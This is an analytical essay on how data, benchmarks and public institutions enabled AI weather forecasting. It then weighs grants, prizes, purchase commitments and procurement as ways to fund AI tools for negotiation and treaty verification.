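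Raw observations would have been a poor substitute. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained part of a newer Google model directly on weather station data and found strong biases where stations were few, such as in the Andes and the Himalayas. They greatly reduced the problem by adding 2,000 imaginary stations per hour, with values from ERA5 and the European centre's more recent analyses.

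Researchers also needed to agree on what counted as a good forecast. WeatherBench, which university researchers and a scientist at the European centre released in 2020, packaged ERA5 data with standard scores so that teams could compare their models. Lam and colleagues credit such benchmarks with helping the field advance. Google led the second version of WeatherBench, so companies also helped with the scoring. But weather services had been comparing their forecasts with each other for decades, and GraphCast's tests followed the format of the European centre's scorecard.

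Forecasts can be tested against new weather observations every day, without a panel of experts to judge them. A team can hold back a recent year of data for testing, as the GraphCast team did, or publish a forecast and compare it with the weather that follows.

### From GraphCast to the systems of 2026

The European centre's most detailed single forecast was called HRES, and its physics-based ensemble is called ENS. The learned systems overtook both within a few years.

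| System | Builder | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2022) | Google DeepMind | HRES | Better on 90% of 1,380 targets |
| GenCast (2023) | Google DeepMind | ENS | Better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets |
| AIFS ENS (2025) | European centre | ENS | Up to 25% better in the upper air, worse on surface wind |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | Google | AIFS ENS, version 2 | About 10% better in the upper air during the first week |

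A target is one quantity to forecast, such as the temperature at a certain height three days ahead. The GenCast figure comes from the first version of the paper. Nature Asia gives 97.2% for the version that *Nature* published in 2024.

These win rates don't measure how much better the winning model was. On a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, GraphCast's error was 7% to 14% lower than that of HRES. The targets also overlap, because a model that predicts the temperature well at one height will probably do well at the next. Blurring helped GraphCast somewhat, but when Lam and colleagues blurred both forecasts as favourably as possible, GraphCast still won on 88% of targets.

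The European centre soon built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The single-forecast version went into daily operation on 25 February 2025, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it beat the physics-based system on the vast majority of variables and lead times. An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed in July. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of forecasting for renewable energy in the Alps, describes AIFS as about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems.

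Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* gives two examples of the ensemble's performance. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025, AIFS ENS and the physics-based ensemble both indicated a possible extreme event but predicted too little rain, and AIFS ENS was further off. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS came closer than the physics-based ensemble to the observed temperatures in a French heatwave.

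Version 2 of AIFS arrived on 12 May 2026 and added ocean wave forecasts, among other things. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports wave-height errors about 10% lower than the physics-based model's.

WeatherNext 3 has the best published scores of 2026. In Google's six-week comparison with the new AIFS ENS in July and August, it scored better on all the upper-air variables. It also makes a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours, because it takes in satellite images directly. In a separate test on 2024 data, its short-range temperature forecasts at weather stations it hadn't trained on were up to 40% better than those of ENS.

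Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3 is about 5% better at forecasting the upper air than the version Google published a little over a year earlier, which means it can forecast about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Physics-based forecasting traditionally gained about a day per decade, so a six-hour gain would have taken about two and a half years.

Google ran these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check much of this field. For example, Rasp and colleagues cite the US National Hurricane Center's report on the 2025 season as evidence that an earlier Google model led in forecasting tropical cyclones. In March 2026, six months before WeatherNext 3, the private forecaster Climate Impact Company ranked the European centre's two ensembles first for North America and found GraphCast competitive (*AIFS ENS and ECM ENS Remain Top North America Medium-range Forecast Models*,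 2026).

### Record heat and "rain pox"

Average scores don't show how forecasts perform in the most dangerous weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for times when a place on land was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same month from 1979 to 2017, the period on which the AI models had mostly trained. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point separately.

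HRES beat GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi on these records at nearly all lead times, even though the AI models mostly did better on ordinary days. The AI models underestimated the heat during hot records and the cold during cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly as the weather went further past the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme weather in their training data.

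Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred could favour a model that predicts too many records. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on days when the forecasts predicted a record, and HRES still performed best. They did not test AIFS or WeatherNext. They expect newer ensemble models to have similar trouble because those models are trained on the same historical data. This is plausible but untested. Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts only up to 4 millimetres in six hours and left extreme rain for later work, so their results don't settle the question for rain.

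The newer scores have also left some flaws. WeatherNext 3's training score checks each place separately, so it does little to keep forecasts for neighbouring places consistent, and individual forecasts sometimes show faint hexagons in the rain. AlphaChip had a more serious version of this problem, but forecasters can see the hexagons and work on a better score.

Another weakness is that most of these models still start from a physics-based analysis. Soon after AIFS went into operation, it began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". One cause was an update to ECMWF's physics-based system, which changed the soil moisture values that AIFS received. Tests before the next big update, in 2026, showed that it would increase the old AIFS's errors in temperatures near the ground by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained AIFS on data from the new system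 and launched both on the same day.

Some forecasters now combine the two methods. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares other models with hybrids, in which a learned model guides the large-scale pattern and a physics-based model fills in the detail. The European centre is also testing a system that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. For now, though, a government that stopped funding physics-based forecasting because AI had overtaken it would cut off the AI's supply of data.

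### Who deserves the credit

ERA5, a global weather record, made it possible to build these systems. Energy traders, insurers and airlines had wanted better forecasts for decades. A trader who knows that the wind will drop tomorrow can buy electricity before the price rises, and an airline can save fuel by avoiding headwinds. These customers are rich, but none is known to have assembled a global record that could replace ERA5. They had little reason to, since ERA5 was free, and it is hard to say what they would have done without it.

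Work at company labs explains the timing better. *AIFS* (2024) describes how, after some exploratory work in 2018, Google, Huawei and NVIDIA built models that beat the leading physics-based ones on many standard scores, and the European centre then decided to build its own. The first operational AIFS came just over two years after the GraphCast paper.

The companies had more experts in neural networks than the public centres did, and they could try unusual methods without being responsible for the next morning's storm warnings. Lack of money probably didn't hold the public centres back. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, or 21,500 chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that costs around $65,000, plus salaries and failed experiments. A weather service that runs a supercomputer could have afforded it.

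Companies and public weather centres have since adopted each other's ideas. The Canadian, Japanese and American weather services all based models on GraphCast's published design. In McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' comparison, these models had errors similar to those of the European centre's physics-based model on a basic measure of temperature. The European centre developed a way to train ensembles directly on CRPS, and Lang and Magnusson report that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind later adopted it. WeatherNext 3 uses this method. Without the companies, public centres would probably have reached the same point a few years later.

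Private demand explains more about how people use the forecasts than about why the models were built. WeatherBELL's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More*, for instance, advertises a full set of products based on the European centre's model. Google and NVIDIA had some commercial reason to build their own models, because Google shows forecasts to its users and NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on. But little public evidence shows that traders, insurers or airlines paid for the first learned models, or how much they spend on AI forecasts today.

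Energy traders earn most from forecasts their rivals don't have, whereas the public benefits most when everyone gets a flood warning. If companies had built models only for traders, they might have made them just as accurate but kept them secret. Instead, the European centre publishes AIFS for anyone to download and is piloting a package that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on machines much like desktop computers, according to *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026). That could matter a great deal in countries that can't afford a supercomputer.

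Public bodies also supplied a user for the forecasting models. Weather services had a duty to issue forecasts, a budget for doing so, and staff who could test a new model. This isn't commercial demand, because the services don't expect to earn the money back. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, also had good data and a clear score, but no foreign ministry needed it, and Meta moved on to other work.

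### What negotiators and inspectors don't have

The weather example supports the view that data and a good score can matter more than revenue. The prospects for AI tools in peace talks are less encouraging, because few fields have data and scores this good. Researchers working on a settlement for Ukraine had hundreds of peace treaties, compared with the roughly 57,000 six-hourly global snapshots in GraphCast's 39 years of training data. Google needed six weeks to show that WeatherNext 3 beats AIFS ENS, but a fair test of a tool for negotiating ceasefires would take years.

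Weather services also have good reasons to share data. Storms cross borders, so each country gains from its neighbours' measurements, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather data even during the Cold War. By contrast, a country's minimum terms in a negotiation, or pictures from inside its nuclear plants, are worth more to it if they stay secret.

Weather also doesn't respond to forecasts, whereas a government hiding a weapons plant adapts to avoid detection, and a negotiator may bluff because the other side is trying to predict what it will accept. Rain pox shows how badly a good model can fail when its inputs change slightly, even though nobody meant to fool it. An opponent would look for such changes on purpose. A high score on past cases is therefore much weaker evidence of a model's reliability in verification than in forecasting.

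Seismic monitoring is probably the closest match to weather forecasting. The CTBTO has years of continuous recordings, and earthquakes provide new examples for its software every day. But those recordings include few nuclear tests, just as ERA5 includes few cases of record heat, and these rare events matter most. Physics helps with both. HRES can predict heat that nobody has measured before because its equations still apply, and VISA doesn't need many past explosions to learn from. Physics can't help a negotiator in the same way, because no equation describes what a government will accept.

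## What public funding can change

AI weather forecasting grew out of public spending on data, tests and a service that could use the results. Mediation and treaty verification lack some or all of these, and no single kind of spending would supply what is missing.

Push funding pays for the work whatever the result, and includes grants, datasets and free computing time. Pull funding pays only for a result, through prizes, purchase commitments and procurement contracts. A government can also pass a law that requires companies to use a tool, which creates demand at little cost to the taxpayer.

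### Data and a way to keep score

Data and scoring usually have to come first, because a funder can't judge which builder deserves more money if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Protein Data Bank and the ERA5 weather record are the best successes so far, although their funders weren't thinking of AI. Governments now fund some datasets with AI in mind. The US National Science Foundation offered $100 million for such datasets in July 2026, with proposals due on 4 November, according to Skinner (2026). It is too early for results.

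Forethought wants similar work on negotiation, starting with benchmarks for negotiating tools. It thinks a prize for a better benchmark might achieve more than paying people to collect data. It also recommends saving the notes and conversations behind finished work. For peace talks, that would mean keeping the drafts and rejected offers as well as the signed text. Recording 40,000 practice negotiations between hobbyists would cost about a fifth of the National Science Foundation's $100 million.

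Data also stays useful longer than most software. AlphaFold was trained on an archive nearly 50 years old, while Cicero looked dated within weeks. Forethought therefore prefers curating good datasets to building improvements that suit only one generation of models.

### Small grants for a first version

A new company often needs money to show that its idea works, but can't raise it until it has done so. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives small grants meant to solve this problem. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, studied the Department of Energy's part of the programme, which covered 7,436 applicants and $884 million in awards over three decades.

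Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so a firm just above the cut-off should be much like one just below it. Any later difference is probably due to the grant. Winning $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. Winners also produced about three times as many patents within three years.

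The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes rather than by signalling quality to investors. The officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed, so investors could learn very little from an award. Santoleri et al. found similar evidence in a European programme, where firms that received a quality stamp but no money did no better afterwards.

Winners could apply for a second grant of $1 million, but it did much less than the first. Its only measurable effect was a small increase in patents, as Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Cohen et al. (2026), who took part in reviews of the programme at five agencies, concluded that it works, but in different ways at different agencies.

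AI researchers may need computing as much as money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project* offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and more cloud computing than most academics can get. It announced its first awards only in February 2026, so there is no record of results yet.

A prototype won't attract investors if they can't see any customers for it. The firms Howell studied were selling energy technology, but a company with a working prototype of a treaty inspection tool would still have almost nobody to sell it to.

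### How large a reward has to be

A government can replace the missing customers by promising to pay for a tool that works. A builder deciding whether to try has to allow for failure. Suppose a tool costs $60 million to attempt, works 30% of the time and will earn nothing from anyone else. The builder breaks even when

0.3 × reward = $60 million,

so the reward has to be at least $200 million.

A $200 million payment for success is larger than a $60 million grant, but the funder pays it only 30% of the time, so the average cost is the same. The difference is that the builder carries the risk of failure, which affects who applies. A builder that privately knows its chance of success is only 5% would accept a $60 million grant. It wouldn't spend $60 million of its own money on a 5% chance of $200 million, which is worth $10 million on average.

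The minimum is sensitive to the details.

| Change to the example | Smallest reward that works |
|---|---|
| No change | $200 million |
| The builder expects $40 million of sales if the tool works | $160 million |
| Two builders try independently, and share the reward if both succeed | $235 million |
| The reward comes five years after the spending, and the builder needs a return of 10% a year | $322 million |
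| The builder sees a one-in-four chance that the funder won't pay | $267 million |
| A $10 million prototype reveals whether the tool will work | $83 million |

The prototype matters so much because the builder spends the other $50 million only if it succeeds. If a grant pays for the prototype, a builder who already knows that the tool works needs a reward of only $50 million. Combining push and pull funding can therefore cost less than offering a large prize alone.

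Doubt about payment is especially serious when a single buyer, such as a treaty organisation, can force the price down once the tool exists. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows how a binding promise made in advance solves this problem, and finds that the best terms depend heavily on how close the product is to completion.

### The $1.5 billion vaccine commitment

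The best-known test of such a promise involved pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 500,000 children a year. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines for poor countries. According to Gavi, the international alliance that buys many of those countries' vaccines, each manufacturer had to supply a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose, and got the same share of the $1.5 billion. A company that offered 50 million doses a year would receive $375 million, an average of 75 cents a dose on top of the price.

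Vaccination spread unusually fast. The Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) reports that 53 countries introduced the vaccines in the first six years, compared with 19 for each of two earlier vaccines over a similar period. Poor countries got access one year after rich ones, while an earlier pneumococcal vaccine had taken nine years to reach them. The vaccines averted an estimated 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by 2015.

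The commitment did much less to encourage invention. Two suitable vaccines were already in late development when donors chose the disease, and both arrived roughly when their makers had always expected. Boston Consulting Group concluded that the commitment had very little effect on research. It persuaded GSK and Pfizer to build more factory capacity, but the buyers held back part of the orders to attract a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer then expanded less than they might have, and shortages delayed some countries' programmes.

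The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, won a supply agreement in June 2020, ten years after the first agreements (PATH, 2020). It had also received grants from the Gates Foundation, so its entry can't be credited to the commitment alone.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, give a later total of more than 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. All three helped design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside assessment, points out that the paper's claims about the benefits rest on rough comparisons with other vaccines. Boston Consulting Group didn't try to calculate a return on the $1.5 billion, because too much else was happening. Gavi had spent another $1.18 billion on the same vaccines by March 2015, for example, and the World Health Organization had recommended them.

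This record suggests that a purchase commitment for AI would work better for getting a nearly finished tool into use than for producing one from scratch. Signal timing for AI chips is close enough to completion for a commitment to help, while many other ways of verifying an AI treaty still need years of research. The vaccine commitment also described the product in detail and had an independent committee to decide whether a vaccine met the description. Nobody could describe a good peace mediator as clearly, so a prize for one would have to wait until there is a better way to score mediators.

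### A first customer or a legal duty

Some tools work in tests but have no record of real use, so every customer wants somebody else to go first. A government can be the first customer. The US Air Force did this through its small-business programme, in which the initial awards are usually about $150,000. The Air Force traditionally asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need.

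Howell and her colleagues again compared winners with near-winners. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and increased the firm's venture capital and patents. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these. This is partly because open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defence contracts, but openness also helped firms that applied to both kinds of competition.

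A foreign ministry could try the same approach by asking companies to propose uses of AI in its negotiations, then paying for trials of the best ideas. The approach is less suited to treaty verification, because rival governments have to agree on exactly what an inspection device measures and reveals, which leaves its builders much less freedom.

A law can give customers a reason to adopt a tool when they have none. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust by 90% within about five years. Regulators extended the deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Carmakers and their customers paid for the converters, so the direct cost to the government was small. Pressure for chip location checks is having a similar effect on NVIDIA. But no legislature has authority over all the parties to a treaty, and a legal duty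 to use a tool in one country may make the other countries trust it less.

### Does public money add to private effort?

Public money achieves little if it pays for work that companies would have done anyway. It could even reduce the total amount of work done, for instance if publicly funded projects hire scarce researchers away from companies. Economists call this displacement of private work "crowding out". It is hard to detect because governments and companies both tend to fund promising fields, so their spending can rise together without either causing the other.

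Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used partly accidental differences in funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH scores grant applications, and each of its institutes funds them in order until its budget runs out. Close to the cut-off, luck largely determines whether a research area wins slightly more or fewer grants than expected. The researchers compared areas that won more than expected with areas that won fewer, and traced the grants to scientific articles and then to company patents that cited those articles. They also counted related patents that didn't cite the work, so that the total would reflect any crowding out.

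An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more private patents. A patent is only an early step toward a medicine, and most patents are worth little. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. This spillover is good for science as a whole, but it also shows that funders have little control over which research their money advances. A grant for vaccine design may speed up other biological work, including work with dangerous uses.

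Defence spending allows a different test because military research budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with the commercial prospects of an industry such as chemicals. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied data on 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. They used each industry's usual share of the money to predict how national budget changes would affect it, and used those predictions to isolate the effect of public funding.

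Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3.0 billion of defence research led to an estimated $1.9 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents per public dollar. They caution that these results don't show that defence research is the best way to encourage innovation, since they didn't compare it with other public research.

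The energy grants Howell studied didn't crowd out private money on average either, and they helped most in young firms and immature markets such as solar and wind. But an earlier study by Scott Wallsten, which Howell cites, found that the small-business programme did crowd out private money in the 1980s. Howell's later work suggests that this still happens among larger firms that win many awards.

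All these studies concern fields where an industry was ready to use the results. Coordination tools mostly lack such an industry, so public funding should crowd out less private work there, but companies are also less likely to add money of their own. A funder may have to pay for every stage from dataset to daily use.

Public money can also change who gets to use the results. Howell and her colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding. The researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved, their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, and they published less. This seems to be largely because private funders stepped in and claimed the results. Such private control would be a problem for a treaty inspection tool, because a government won't trust a rival country's device that its own experts can't examine.

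### Where public AI money is going

The largest new programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies and lists 18 challenges, including drug discovery, microelectronics, the electricity grid and weapons design. None of the 18 is about diplomacy, mediation or helping groups reach agreement.

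Skinner reports that 278 energy department projects will share up to $5 billion, while the White House gives its figure as the total for all agencies. The White House account seems more likely, since the March call for applications offered only $293 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Skinner also reports that the Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and more than $1.3 billion in 2027.

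The Department of Energy's fuller list of challenges includes the closest project to treaty verification, an AI system that would combine satellite images, environmental sensors, intelligence and public information to detect secret nuclear weapons programmes. It would have to distinguish military activity from that of a growing number of civilian reactors, which is also a large part of an international inspector's job. But it would rely partly on secret intelligence and look for weapons work by "our adversaries", so those countries would have little reason to accept its findings. The same list includes a project to cut the development time of conventional and nuclear weapons from years to months.

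Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has a smaller programme that focuses much more directly on coordination. Its *Scaling Trust* describes nearly £50 million in funding for AI agents that can coordinate securely. The programme pays for open-source tools, basic research and a competition called the Arena, where agents will run small businesses in a physical space and teams will compete for a multi-million-pound prize pool. The Arena is due to open in early 2027, so it has no results yet.

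| Programme | Public commitment | Main aim | Work relevant to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Science, industry and defence | Mainly detection of secret nuclear programmes |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Secure cooperation between AI agents | Most of it, though largely for commerce |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly private | Making AI systems behave as intended | No direct work on negotiation or treaties |

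At $1.30 to the pound, Scaling Trust is worth about $65 million, or 1.3% of the Genesis total. Peace negotiators will get less than that, because ARIA hopes to make it cheaper to find trading partners and to negotiate and enforce agreements, all of which companies will pay for. ARIA aims to fund capabilities that are unlikely to arrive without its support. The open tools and the research on proving facts about the physical world probably qualify, and treaty inspectors might be able to use both. The case for funding AI agents that buy and sell is weaker, because Pactum was negotiating for Walmart years ago.

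The Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which could make an AI mediator or inspector more trustworthy but won't produce one. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. The government also promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the project later wrote on its own page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

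### Does public money follow industry?

The Genesis Mission is evidence for the complaint that governments fund what companies already want. Drug and chip companies are among the richest customers for narrow AI, and the mission includes a challenge for each. Companies also contribute to the mission, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including computing credits and access to AI models. Companies that provide these may gain customers among the scientists who learn to use them.

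According to Skinner, though, companies lead only 19 of the department's 278 projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and nonprofits four. Genesis also has a challenge on detecting biological threats, which includes better screening of DNA orders. The Pentagon plans to spend $30 million on a computing project for biosecurity in the 2026 financial year and $150 million the next. These protective tools have few private buyers, so public funding doesn't simply follow commercial demand.

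National interest may explain the pattern better than industry does. A government gets most of the benefit when it improves its own weapons or makes its own citizens safer. A treaty or a neutral mediator also benefits other countries, including rivals, and the government can't charge them for it. Arrow's argument about companies then applies to governments too, and even a generous national research budget may leave coordination tools underfunded. In the vaccine commitment, six donors got around this problem by sharing the cost.

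### Can officials choose well?

Howell found that the energy grants worked even though officials' rankings of applicants didn't predict success. If governments can't pick winners in advance, it makes sense for them to fund many small attempts and see which succeed. The $60 million from the earlier example would fund 400 grants of $150,000. If these had the same effect as the energy grants, about 36 more companies would attract venture capital. This figure is probably too high for tools without an obvious market.

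Bad grant rules can do as much damage as bad funding choices. Firms that wanted the second energy grant couldn't change their business strategy or be majority-owned by investors. Almost 40% of the firms that won the first grant didn't apply for the second, and these were disproportionately firms that had already attracted venture capital. In AI, a new general-purpose model can make a plan obsolete within months, so a grant that forbids changes of plan would be especially wasteful.

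Small grants can't pay for secure inspection hardware, which costs far more than $150,000, and two governments can't adopt 400 different versions of it. A funder could first pay for many small prototypes, test them against people trying to cheat, and save the large contract for the few that pass.

### How long would the lead last?

Public funding might deliver even a well-chosen tool only slightly sooner than the market or better general-purpose models would have. Companies could also stop working on the tool once a government pays for it, leaving the total effort about the same.

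Forethought accepts this risk. It suggests choosing tools with few customers, or work that is hard to automate because it needs biological experiments or people, as in a trial with real negotiators. An early tool may also collect data that improves the next one, or persuade companies that a market exists. Forethought argues that even a brief lead can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time.

This is right in principle, but its value depends on knowing when the crucial time will be. Suppose the $60 million tool would help a set of arms control talks succeed, a benefit worth $1 billion, and public money again has a 30% chance of bringing it forward by 12 months. If the talks are equally likely to happen in any month of the next ten years, the chance that they fall within those 12 months is only 10%. The expected benefit is then 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $30 million, half the cost of the attempt.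 If the funder knows that the talks will fall within a particular two-year period, and can place the 12-month lead inside it, the chance rises to 50% and the expected benefit to $150 million.

Some dates, such as a treaty's expiry, are known years ahead, but crises usually come with little warning. A funder who can't predict them would do better to pay for things that stay useful for a long time, such as negotiation records, shared tests and trained staff.

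The lead also has to be long enough for people to start using the tool. If inspectors need two years to test a new device and get both governments to accept it, a device finished six months before the talks won't help. Forethought observes that speeding up a technology is easier than slowing down a dangerous one, because anyone can do it without first getting everyone else's agreement. A verification tool can be built that way, but inspectors still need the consent of every government they will inspect to use it.
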